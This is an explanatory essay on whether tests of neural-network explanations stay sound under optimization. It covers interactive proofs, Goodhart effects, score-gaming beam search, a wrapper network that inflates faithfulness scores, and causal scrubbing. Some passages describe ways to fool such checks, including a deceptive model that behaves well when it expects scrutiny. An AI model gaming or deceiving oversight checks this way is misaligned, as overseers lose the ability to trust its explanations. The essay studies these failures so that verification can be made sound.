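# Can tests of neural network explanations be trusted when the explanations are optimized to pass them?

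## What it means for a check on an explanation to be sound

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets a network's millions or billions of numerical parameters, adjusting them until the outputs are good enough. A person who reads those parameters learns almost nothing about what the network is doing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the inside of the network, therefore search for what Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, call "faithful simplifications", which are algorithms that a human can follow and that agree with what the low-level details do.

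Explanations of neural networks can be convincing and wrong, so researchers test them, usually with an automatic procedure that returns a score or verdict. They designed most of these procedures for hypotheses written by a careful colleague. Now a search procedure or a language model often produces the explanation, and sometimes the score is what the search or training maximizes. For example, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a pipeline in which one AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain a model's surprising behaviour, and a separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation. How far can we trust such a verdict when the explanation has been optimized to score well?

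### A small example

Suppose a small network labels film reviews as positive or negative. This network is the target model, the model being explained. The explainer is whatever produces a claim about the target model, whether a person, a search procedure or another trained model. The checker is the procedure that tests the claim.

When the target model processes a review, each of its internal units computes a number, called its activation, and passes it to later units. Unit 7 might have an activation of 0 on most reviews and 4.2 on "A triumph, see it twice!" An explainer looks at the ten reviews on which unit 7 is most active and writes, "Unit 7 detects praise." A checker can test this explanation by using it to predict the unit's activations on other reviews and comparing the predictions with the real activations.

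Good predictions do not show that unit 7 matters for the label, so researchers test this by ablation. They remove the unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to the value it had on another review, and run the rest of the network as before. If the label flips, the target model was relying on the unit. Some explanations make a larger claim about a circuit, a small subset of the network's parts that supposedly produces a given behaviour on its own ("units 7, 12 and 31, and the connections between them, produce the positive label"). To test such a claim, the checker ablates everything outside the circuit and sees whether the label stays the same. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* similarly treats a hypothesis as a statement of which activations one can swap for values from other inputs without changing the behaviour.

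Now suppose that unit 7 responds to exclamation marks, which enthusiastic reviewers use much more often than disappointed ones on the website that supplied the reviews. The explanation "Unit 7 detects praise" is then false, but it will still do well in the prediction test. Ablating the unit does not expose the mistake either, because the unit does push the label towards positive.

### Completeness and soundness

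Computer scientists have precise terms for checks on claims from an untrustworthy source. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines a system in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power that a statement is true. The two exchange messages, and the verifier may flip coins. If the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier must accept with overwhelming probability. If the statement is false, the probability that the verifier accepts must be negligible, whatever strategy the prover uses.

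One of their examples shows how a verifier can obtain the second guarantee from a prover it does not trust. The prover claims that a number y is not a perfect square modulo x, which is hard to determine when x is large. The verifier flips n coins in secret. For each coin, it picks a random number and squares it, and on tails it also multiplies the square by y. It sends the n results to the prover, who must say whether each one is a square. If y is not a square, multiplying by it always turns a square into a non-square, so a prover with unlimited computing power can determine every coin flip. If y is a square, the results for heads and tails look exactly alike, and the prover can only guess. It guesses all n coins correctly with probability 2^-n, which is less than one in a million for twenty coins. This probability does not depend on the prover's honesty or intelligence, so the verifier,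 as Goldwasser and colleagues put it, need only trust the randomness of its own coin tosses.

Carried over to explanations, the conditions read as follows.

- Completeness: a true explanation, properly presented, passes with probability at least c.
- Soundness: every false explanation, whoever or whatever produced it, passes with probability at most s.

The probabilities here are over the checker's random choices, such as which reviews it draws or which units it ablates, and not over explanations. A checker that accepts everything has perfect completeness but no soundness, and one that rejects everything has perfect soundness but no completeness, so a useful checker needs both, with c greater than s. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, use the equivalent condition that the two error rates, 1 − c and s, must add up to less than 1.

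Soundness concerns every false explanation, but researchers usually validate a check in a much weaker way. Suppose a laboratory runs its new check on 400 hypotheses from its archive that later work refuted, and the check accepts 4. That false acceptance rate of 1% is respectable, but it is an average over the mistakes that honest researchers in that laboratory happened to make. It does not limit how often the check would accept mistakes of a kind that none of them made, and nothing restricts an optimizer to the familiar kinds.

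Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) make this distinction between worst-case and average-case guarantees in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. They want a model to prove each of its answers to a fixed verification algorithm. The verifier's soundness must hold for every input, every wrong answer and every prover, while the model's success at convincing the verifier is only averaged over a distribution of inputs. If the verifier has soundness error s and accepts a fraction β of the model's answers, then at least β − s of the answers are correct. So if a checker with s = 0.01 accepted 90% of an explainer's explanations, at least 89% of them would be true, however the explainer produced them. The archive figure of 1% doesn't support this inference, because it may not hold for the next explainer.

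In that work a human writes the verifier and proves its error bound by analysing the algorithm. Checkers of explanations are often language models, and nobody can prove much about them. In theory, repeating the check helps. *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives the standard bound: if a false claim passes one round with probability q, it passes T rounds with probability at most q^T. The same paper acknowledges that the conditions for this bound do not automatically hold when the verifier is a language model with fixed parameters, especially near the limit of its competence, so it measures how well the verdicts separate good answers from bad instead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) identifies independence between rounds as the assumption that tends to fail. A fixed model that misses a flaw in one round will probably miss it in later rounds too.

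### Choosing the best of many candidates

Even if a checker passes each false explanation only 1% of the time, a search that tries enough of them will probably find one that passes. Suppose these passes happen by luck, because the checker tests each explanation on a limited number of reviews. A search procedure generates n candidates, all of them false, and reports one that passes. If the candidates pass or fail independently, all of them fail with probability 0.99^n, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 10% for n = 10, 63% for n = 100 and 99% for n = 500. The checker's error rate for each explanation is still 1%, but a reader who sees only the reported explanation doesn't know how many others failed.

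Passing a check is weaker evidence that an explanation is true when true explanations are rare. Suppose one in a thousand of the explainer's attempts is true, and the check passes every true explanation and 1% of false ones. Among a thousand candidates, about one true explanation and ten false ones will pass, so a passing explanation is true about one time in eleven.

The count n should also include other people's attempts. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied a public leaderboard for question-answering systems that must point to the sentences supporting their answers. They report that the automatic scores correlate poorly with human ratings of the explanations, and that the scores become less informative the more often people use them.

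Real candidates are seldom independent. A language model that writes 500 explanations of unit 7 will produce many that differ only in wording, and paraphrases pass or fail together. If the 500 fall into 50 groups of ten that always get the same result, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.99^50, about 40% instead of 99%. However, it is hard to tell how many distinct groups a search has covered. A cruder bound holds whether or not the candidates are independent. The chance that at least one of n false candidates passes is never more than n times s. To guarantee a risk of at most 5% across 500 candidates fixed in advance, s must therefore be 0.0001 or less, which two independent rounds of the 1% check would achieve. A search that uses earlier scores to propose later candidates may move towards false explanations that pass, and the 1% rate is then wrong for the candidates it tries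 last.

"1% of false explanations pass" can describe two different checkers. The first gives every false explanation a 1% chance of passing on each fresh draw of reviews, while the second always passes the same 1% of false explanations and never passes the rest. If 100 independent false candidates are run through either checker, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The difference appears when someone retests the winner on new reviews. With the first checker, a false winner passed by luck and fails the retest 99% of the time, but with the second it passes again. For example, "unit 7 detects praise" would pass on another million reviews even if the unit actually responds to exclamation marks, because praise and exclamation marks go together on the whole website. More data of the same kind would only make the false explanation look better established. To catch it, the checker needs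 different data, such as warm reviews without exclamation marks.

The two checkers have the same average error, but the first has s = 0.01 and the second has s = 1. Soundness depends on the false explanation most likely to pass, and the second checker has one that it always accepts. Many of the failures that occur when explanations are optimized are of this second kind, and holding out a test set, the usual remedy against luck, does not prevent them.

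### When the score is the goal plus an error

Pass or fail is a coarse way to describe a check that returns a number. For scores, the usual starting point is Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally this is too strong, as optimizing an imperfect measure often works well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask when it does, using about the simplest model one could write down:

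M = G + ξ

G is the goal, here how faithful an explanation is to the target model. M is the measured score, and ξ is the error, the difference between M and G. Optimization means keeping only the top fraction of candidates by M and progressively shrinking that fraction. The question is what happens to G among the remaining candidates.

The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. An error of ten standard deviations practically never occurs under a normal distribution, but huge errors occasionally occur under a power law. A candidate's extremely high score will usually come from whichever is more prone to extreme values, its true quality or the error.

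If goal and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between M and G among the survivors falls very slowly towards zero, while G keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give the rate in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. If the error is independent and has a quarter of the goal's variance, candidates that score above some high threshold m have an expected goal of about 0.8m. They call this case benign because the survivors are excellent even though the measure no longer ranks them. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, G rises for a while and then stays flat, so further selection gains nothing. If the goal is still bounded but the error follows a power law, G rises, then falls, and under extreme selection returns to the average of unselected candidates.

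Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find the same divide in the theory of training language models on a learned reward. If error and true value are independent and true value has no upper bound, selecting for a high score raises true value without bound when the error's tail is thin enough, but yields no gain in the limit when the tail is heavy enough. They also examined two reward models and found the rewards consistent with thin tails, so there is no reason to assume heavy tails in every case.

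The model does undermine the practice of validating a score by its correlation with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that with thick-tailed errors, selecting more sharply than the top 49% can be counterproductive even at a correlation of 0.9, which would delight most people who design metrics. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%. Safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, and a search over thousands of explanations is far more selective than picking the top 1%.

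One of the model's assumptions is that the error is independent of the goal. This seems doubtful for explanations, since a given check overrates certain kinds of false explanation. Without independence, the outcome can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet strong selection drives the goal towards minus infinity because the worst candidates have the thickest error tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another case in which the goal falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the power-law error has a somewhat thinner tail. The thickness of the tail therefore determines the outcome only when the error is independent of the goal.

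Most scores for explanations also have a ceiling. Neither a correlation nor the fraction of variance explained can exceed 1, for example. Strictly speaking, a bounded error has no heavy tail, although Kwa and colleagues note that it can behave like a heavy-tailed error over the range it covers. For such scores, it is probably better to ask directly whether faithful explanations are more common near the ceiling than false ones that the check overrates. No theorem answers that for a particular check, so it has to be tested by experiment.

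### Four kinds of optimization pressure

"Optimized to pass the test" can mean several things, and a check that survives one of them may fail under the next.

Choosing the best of many candidates is the mildest form of optimization. It changes neither the explainer nor the population of explanations it draws from, so the n-times-s bound applies and testing on fresh data removes explanations that won by luck.

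Training the explainer on the score changes the population of explanations being checked. After a few thousand steps of gradient descent or reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), the explainer may produce kinds of explanations that did not exist when somebody measured the check's error rate. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing an imperfect reward does harm. They trained agents in small simulated environments where they could also compute the true reward, and in 19.3% of the experiments the true reward fell from its peak as the optimization grew stronger. Explanations raise a further worry because, as *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) states, one can define an explainer that performs optimally on any given evaluation metric. A top score from such an explainer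 is evidence that the optimization succeeded, but whether it is evidence of anything else depends on the metric.

Sometimes the checker is trained too, usually because it is itself a neural network. If explainer and checker train together and acceptance rates rise, the checker may have become more discerning, or the two may have settled on signals that lead the checker to accept but mean something else to an outside reader. Hammond and Adam-Day analyse this kind of training as a game between provers and verifiers. Researchers hope that the equilibria of such games, the stable points at which training might come to rest, coincide with valid proof systems. For the simplest version, in which the prover sends a single message and the verifier decides, Hammond and Adam-Day prove that there is a problem for which being at an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. Ordinary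 training also minimizes the average error, while soundness concerns the worst case. In their example, a verifier for computer code trained on the average will usually be right about unseen code, but a prover may still be able to fool it with particular incorrect programs. Some designs address this by adding an opponent, for example by training a classifier against a second, dishonest prover.

The last kind of pressure is deliberate deception by a model that can anticipate what the checker will do and has a reason to want a false explanation accepted. Training finds a gap in the check only if its updates happen to lead there, whereas a deceiver can look for one. A deceiver can also give true explanations whenever it expects close scrutiny, so a good record on past tests is weak evidence that its other explanations are true. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial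 Contexts* (2022) considers a similar problem between institutions, where an examiner has to judge explanations designed by a party with an interest in hiding discrimination by its decision algorithm. It advises examiners who can query the algorithm to ignore the explanations and test the algorithm directly. This only partly solves the problem for neural networks, since people want explanations largely for inputs they cannot test in advance.

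The additive model is of little use here either, because Majka and El-Mhamdi say they considered no malicious players. Soundness in the original sense does cover them. Amit and colleagues require a guarantee that holds against provers that know the verifier's specification and have unlimited computing power. A bound that holds against such provers also holds under the three milder pressures, provided s is small enough for the number of attempts.

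### What counts as a false explanation

All of this assumes that some explanations are false and that there is a fact about which ones are. Amit and colleagues can assume this because their definition starts from a ground-truth function that assigns the correct output to each input, but no such function exists for explanations of a trained network.

Explanations simplify, so they are always wrong about something. If unit 7 responds to exclamation marks in 97% of cases and to words in capital letters in the rest, whether "unit 7 detects exclamation marks" counts as true depends on the error tolerance and range of inputs someone chooses. On the website's own reviews, the praise hypothesis and the exclamation-mark hypothesis predict nearly the same activations. Someone who will only use the network on that website might reasonably ignore the difference, but someone worried about manipulated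 reviews would not.

Human judgment cannot substitute for the missing ground truth. In a thought experiment, Schuff and colleagues keep an explanation unchanged but replace the system it describes with one that works differently. The explanation is as plausible as before, but it is no longer faithful.

One could also define a faithful explanation as one that scores well. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* describes definitions and evaluations as two sides of the same thing, and suggests that working out heuristic explanations first and scoring them afterwards is a detour. This is reasonable if a user only wants to know which words would change the label if deleted, because a search for those words fully answers the question. But it makes the soundness condition empty, since any explanation that passes is then faithful by definition. Someone who reads "unit 7 detects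 praise" and infers what the network will do with a sarcastic review is relying on more than the score measured.

Experiments on whether checks can be fooled need a stand-in for the truth. Some researchers build synthetic networks, or train networks on tasks so simple that they know the mechanism beforehand. This makes wrong explanations easy to identify, but the results apply to ordinary networks only as far as those networks resemble the ones tested. Other researchers compare an explanation with facts about the input. If the text description of an activation mentions a character who does not appear in the passage the target model was given, the description is probably wrong, but the model may instead have misinterpreted the passage. A description can also be right about the passage even though the activation does not contain that information.

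The third stand-in is behaviour on new inputs. If unit 7 detects exclamation marks, adding one to a hostile review should raise the unit's activation. If the unit detects praise, the activation should not rise. Anyone with access to the network can run this test in a minute. It can distinguish these two hypotheses because someone had already thought of both, but it cannot distinguish mechanisms that behave the same on every input anyone has tried.

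## Word-importance explanations found by searching for the best score

One of the simplest explanations of a network's output is a list of the input words that mattered for it. In feature attribution, an explainer gives each word a number for its contribution, and readers usually look only at the few highest-ranked words. Explainers calculate these numbers in different ways. Occlusion deletes one word at a time and records how much the output changes. LIME, one of the most popular explainers, deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. SHAP averages a word's contribution over many partial versions of the text. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. These explainers often disagree about the same sentence, so researchers need a way to choose between them.

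### Two scores for a list of words

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed two scores that became the usual choice for text. Here f(x) is the network's confidence in the label it gave to text x, and r stands for the marked words.

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

If the marked words caused the decision, removing them should greatly reduce the model's confidence, so high comprehensiveness is good. The marked words should also be enough on their own to produce the same decision, so low sufficiency is good.

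Suppose a network labels the review "Funny, warm and beautifully acted" positive with confidence 0.96, and three explainers each mark two words (the numbers are invented).

| Marked words | Confidence without them | Comprehensiveness | Confidence with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny, warm | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| funny, beautifully | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| and, acted | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

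The second explanation has the better result on both scores. But the choice to mark two words was arbitrary, so researchers usually rank all the words and average over several cut-offs. If we remove the words one at a time in the order "funny", "beautifully", "warm", "acted", "and", the confidence might go from 0.96 to 0.92, 0.62, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50. The average drop from 0.96 is 0.29, counting the zero before any word is removed. If we remove "warm" before "beautifully", the average is only 0.26.

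DeYoung and colleagues did not claim to have found the best metrics, and they called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

### Searching for the best ranking

Computing either score requires only the text, the network and the ranking, all of which are available to the explainer. The explainer can therefore search for the ranking that scores best without any theory of what makes a word important. For five words, a computer can try all 120 possible rankings, but nineteen words have about 10^17, too many to try one by one.

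Zhou and Shah avoided this problem with beam search in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. The averaged score is a sum of terms, and each term depends only on which words are at the top of the ranking so far, so the search can score a partial ranking. It tries every word in first place and keeps the B best beginnings, where B is called the beam width. It then extends each of these by every remaining word, keeps the best B again, and repeats until all the words are ranked. The search can miss the best ranking because a low-scoring beginning sometimes leads to a high final score.

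The test used a RoBERTa language model trained to classify the sentiment of sentences that averaged 19 words. The search maximized comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, with a beam width of 100.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
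| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search was also faster than LIME. With a beam width of 1, it reached a difference of 0.697 in 0.38 seconds per explanation, while LIME took 4.75 seconds to reach 0.649. Widening the beam to 100 raised the time to 4.37 seconds but the difference only to 0.720, and most of that gain came from the first ten beams.

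Because the search was designed to optimize this score, Zhou and Shah also checked for a Goodhart effect in other ways. The search still did well on most other deletion-based metrics. Removing words in the order it chose changed the network's decision after 25.2% of the words on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME. They also added random noise to the rankings, expecting that a ranking that exploited the network's odd reactions to particular fragments would then score much worse. With noise, the search's results worsened slightly faster than those of other methods on some metrics, but they remained better on the target scores.

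The third test, which compared the explanations with a known mechanism, is the most informative. Zhou and Shah assigned labels at random, inserted cues in the text that revealed the label, and trained a new network, which had to rely on the cues. When the cue was a single inserted word such as "excellent" or "terrible", the search, LIME and occlusion all found it every time. When the cue was a whole inserted sentence and only one class had it, the search did best, with 92% of its top-ranked words correct against LIME's 84%. When both classes had an inserted sentence, the search fell to 67%, behind LIME and occlusion at 72% and the plain gradient at 70%, even though the gradient had done worst of the real explainers on the target score. The search also trailed SHAP when the cue was a choice between ordinary words, such as "the" for one class and "a" for the other. Zhou and Shah suspect that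 deleting words is poorly suited to this kind of cue, since deleting "the" does not produce the "a" that would signal the other class.

So a ranking with a nearly optimal score can be worse at identifying the words a network uses than a ranking with a mediocre score. The explainers could not have searched for the best result on this third test, because they had no information about which words the experimenters had planted.

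Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who takes comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the measure of quality has "really no reason not to use the beam search explainer directly". This is hard to fault as stated, but the condition is disputed. On the opposing view, the two scores are proxies for how the network reached its decision, which nobody can observe, and a proxy can be good enough to compare explanations that weren't optimized for it without being fit to maximize. They themselves give an example of a flawed metric. Occlusion provably gets the best possible score on a metric that measures whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the decision. But in "This movie is great, superb and beautiful" no single deletion changes the decision, so the metric cannot distinguish good explanations of that sentence from bad ones. Averaging over larger deletions fixes this fault, but not necessarily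 others. Zhou and Shah ultimately recommend judging explanations by whether they help people with a practical task.

### Raising the score by changing the network

The beam-search experiment changed the explanation and left the network alone. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) instead kept the explanations and changed the network, without noticeably changing its behavior on ordinary text.

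They trained a second network, the case detector, to distinguish complete texts, texts reduced to the marked words, and texts with the marked words removed. For the incomplete texts, they also trained it to recover the label the original network had predicted. They then wrapped the original network in a rule that returns the original output for complete texts, confidence 1 in the recovered label for texts with only the marked words, and confidence 0 in that label for texts without them.

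Suppose the original network is 0.7 confident that a review is positive, and 0.4 confident once the marked words are removed. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. With the wrapper, the confidence after removal falls to 0, so comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the maximum for this review. The network still gives the full review the same label, and the explainer still marks the same words.

Averaged over four explainers, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness by 0.59 on Movies, a dataset of film reviews, and by 0.63 on BoolQ, a question-answering dataset. Sufficiency improved by 0.05 on Movies and 0.20 on BoolQ. (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, and with that sign the two scores can never sum to more than 1.) Accuracy on complete texts did not change on either dataset. Sufficiency had little room to improve on Movies because the unmodified network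 was already 85.8% confident, on average, when it saw only the marked words. Nearly all of the 0.05 comes from one explainer, a baseline that marks words at random. The published results for that baseline are identical to two decimal places on both datasets, which may be a copying error, so the sufficiency figures deserve less weight than the comprehensiveness ones.

The random baseline also shows how little the scores can mean. On Movies, the wrapper raised the combined score of words chosen without consulting the network from −0.05 to 0.77, compared with 0.37 for LIME without the wrapper.

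Which of the two experiments should worry a user depends on who controls the network and the explanations. An auditor who has the network and receives explanations from outside only needs to worry about optimized explanations. If one company supplies both, and the auditor trusts the scores, the company can modify the network instead of the explanations.

### Why texts with missing words leave room

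Both scores depend on how the network responds to fragments such as "warm and acted". These fragments are out of distribution, meaning they differ from the complete texts normally used in training, so training does little to constrain the network's responses to them. The wrapper could therefore assign any confidence to fragments without any test on ordinary text revealing the change.

This can cause trouble even when nobody cheats. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes a network that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its output, one replaces the word with a mask symbol and measures the change. But the symbol never occurred in training, so the network's response to it depends on the random starting values of its parameters and the settings its designer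 chose. The explanation therefore depends on these values and settings as well as on what the network learned.

The score also partly reflects how words are removed. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from sentiment sentences by several methods, and accuracy was up to 10 points lower when they replaced the words with zeros than when they used the mask symbol.

### Does training on masked inputs close the gap?

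One fix is to include incomplete texts in the network's training. For each text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy that had the same label but kept only a random 5% to 50% of the words, with the rest masked. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words.

Explanation scores often got worse after the extra training. On BoolQ, the best comprehensiveness any of their methods found fell from 0.73 to 0.48. They argue that high scores are easier to find on an ordinary network because some fragments happen to push its confidence to 0 or 1, and that the extra training removes many of these chance effects. Their own search method, which starts from random sets of words and keeps any small change that improves the score, still did best on the retrained BoolQ networks, scoring 0.48 against LIME's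 0.36. They recommended it for networks trained this way, but warned that they could not guarantee that the network's random starting values no longer mattered.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, took the repair further. They masked anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each training batch. After this training, a statistical test rarely found a difference between the network's internal activations on masked texts and those on comparable validation texts. On 16 datasets the networks lost no accuracy, though they needed roughly twice as much training. Beam search usually gave the best explanations by their measure, which compares the damage from masking the top-ranked words with the damage from masking random ones. Madsen and colleagues accepted optimizing explanations for that measure, but acknowledged that if the measure is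 wrong, it will create unjustified confidence in the explanations. Also, failing to find a difference between masked and ordinary inputs does not prove that there is none.

Masked training therefore deals with much of the accidental problem, but it does little against a developer who wants a high score. A text full of mask symbols is still as easy to recognize, so the developer could train on masked texts and then add the wrapper. An auditor could retrain the network as a precaution, but would then be testing a different network from the one in use.

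A separate network used to judge explanations can also be fooled. EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on randomly masked texts, predicts the label from the marked words alone. Hsia and colleagues took the label the original network had predicted and marked the words in the text that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten marked words, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the original network's 92.5% for the explanations to pass as legitimate. But this method used only the original network's predicted label to choose the words, so the explanations could not show how the network had reached that label.

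### The two scores in 2025 and 2026

The experiments with search and with the wrapper are several years old and used small language models. Researchers still use both scores. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes its metrics, which include these two, as widely recognized to be "reliable and effective", and *CID* (2025) presents a new explainer as more faithful than LIME based on the same two scores. Beating LIME on them is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a search with a beam width of 1 did so in a twelfth of the time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is more careful and lists them under one of several inequivalent ways to measure faithfulness.

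Other work tries to repair these tests. *Noiser* (2025) uses "soft" versions, which blank out random parts of the numbers representing each word, in proportion to its importance, instead of deleting whole words. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes the same technique as a way to reduce the difference between test inputs and real ones. Some difference remains, because a network trained on ordinary text has not seen partly blanked-out words either.

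A comprehensiveness test can also violate completeness, the requirement that true explanations pass. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) consider two models that add up four inputs with fixed weights, so the true importance of each input is known. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other. The correct explanation gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies on fewer inputs. With a pass mark of 0.8, a correct explanation of the first model would fail. Among real networks, they found one whose highest possible score averaged about 0.3 and another whose highest averaged about 0.8.

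To make scores more comparable between networks, Edin and colleagues rescale each score between the lowest and highest values possible for its network. They find those limits with a beam search inspired by the one Zhou and Shah used to generate explanations. Rescaling often changed which networks looked best explained, but mostly preserved the ranking of explainers within a single network. Edin and colleagues list the 2021 paper by Hase and colleagues among eleven studies whose comparisons between networks may be misleading. Part of the fall in scores after masked training could be because the retrained networks rely on more words or combine them differently.

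Someone who can only send queries to a company's model cannot retrain it. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) instead fit a small linear correction to the network's outputs, without changing the network. In their motivating example, a brain-scan classifier switches from "tumor" to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the image, although the tumor is still visible. They train the correction to make the output on a masked input match the network's decision on the full input. They report that LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans then get better sufficiency scores. Some of that improvement follows directly from the training objective, because sufficiency measures how well the prediction survives masking, and they trained the correction to preserve the prediction under masking.

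## Causal scrubbing and hypotheses that pass on average

Many explanations go beyond listing important words and describe what particular parts of a network do, such as counting brackets or copying an earlier word. In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, published causal scrubbing, an automatic test for such explanations. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, who describe it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, wanted it to replace the tests that researchers had been improvising for each case. They also hoped for a procedure that people could use on explanations from automated searches or untrusted researchers, but they concluded that causal scrubbing alone does not provide this.

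### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

To use the test, a researcher first writes the network as a graph in which each node is a computation and each arrow carries its result to another node. The researcher then draws a second, usually much smaller graph, called the interpretation graph, of the algorithm the network supposedly follows. Each node in the interpretation graph maps to a different node of the network. The mapping only pairs up nodes, so the researcher does not have to specify how the network encodes a value such as "true".

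Suppose a network receives three numbers and should output "true" if at least one of the first two is 3 or more. According to the hypothesis, node A computes whether the first number is 3 or more, node B does the same for the second number, and node D computes whether either condition holds. Node C also feeds into D, but under the hypothesis, C and the third number are irrelevant.

If this is right, A should carry the same information on (5, 6, 7) as on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is at least 3 in both. Running the network on (5, 6, 7) with A's activation from (8, 0, 4) should therefore produce the same output. The hypothesis does not permit this swap at B, because 6 is at least 3 and 0 is not. C can take its activation from any input.

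Causal scrubbing makes all the kinds of swap that the hypothesis permits, working backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset, say (5, 6, 7), and note its correct answer, "true".
2. For D, draw another input on which the interpretation graph gives D the same value. (1, 9, 2) qualifies because its second number is at least 3. It becomes the reference for the nodes that feed D.
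3. For A and B, draw inputs that agree with this new reference on the value of each node. A needs a first number below 3, as in (0, 4, 8), and B needs a second number of at least 3, as in (2, 5, 1).
4. For C, draw an input completely at random. If D had several irrelevant nodes feeding it, they would all share this one random input.
5. Treat whatever feeds A and B in the same way, until every path has reached the network's inputs. Then run the network forward on this patchwork and compare its output with the correct answer from step 1.

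Only the correct answer in the final run comes from (5, 6, 7). If the hypothesis is true, D still receives the equivalent of "false" from A and "true" from B, and the network still outputs "true". The researcher repeats the procedure many times and averages the loss, which measures how bad the outputs are. For a true hypothesis, this average, the scrubbed loss, should be about the same as the network's ordinary loss.

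The replacements are always real activations from other inputs, never zeros or averages. A part of the network may never produce a zero or its own average in normal use, so using those values creates the same problem as deleting words from a text. They can also hide what a part does. Chan and colleagues imagine a network trained with random parts switched off, in which module 3 takes over whenever module 2 outputs zero. Setting module 2 to zero would make it look useless, although the network normally relies on it. An activation from another input would not trigger the backup in the same way, and performance would fall. However, while each replacement is realistic on its own, A's activation from one input and B's from another may never occur together in an ordinary run.

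### A score of 72% that is worse than guessing

To make scrubbed losses easier to compare, Chan and colleagues convert them into a percentage of loss recovered. In their main experiment they define it as

loss recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − original loss) / randomized loss

The randomized loss is the network's loss when its outputs are paired with the correct answers for other, randomly chosen inputs. If the original loss is close to zero, the unscrubbed network scores 100% and the randomized pairing scores about 0%. The score can exceed 100% or be negative, and Chan and colleagues caution that it is not very meaningful as a fraction.

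The researchers studied a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It was almost perfect on the randomly generated strings they used, with a loss of 0.0003. Based on earlier work, they believed its classifications depended mostly on three attention heads, components that move information between positions in the string. They thought two heads checked that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal, and the third checked that no bracket closed before it had opened. The last row of the table gives the results of ignoring the string and always assigning a 26% probability to "balanced", the actual share of balanced strings. It is included for comparison and is not one of their hypotheses.

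| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts, one checks the order | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| As above, but the first two also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, with the third head's input broken down by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The most detailed version, covering the inputs of all three heads | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
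| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |

The most detailed hypothesis recovers 72% of the loss, but its loss is more than twice that of a constant guess, which recovers 87% by the same formula. Both percentages are high because the randomized loss is 4.30. The network is extremely confident, so pairing its outputs with the wrong answers produces extremely large losses, and almost anything scores well against that baseline.

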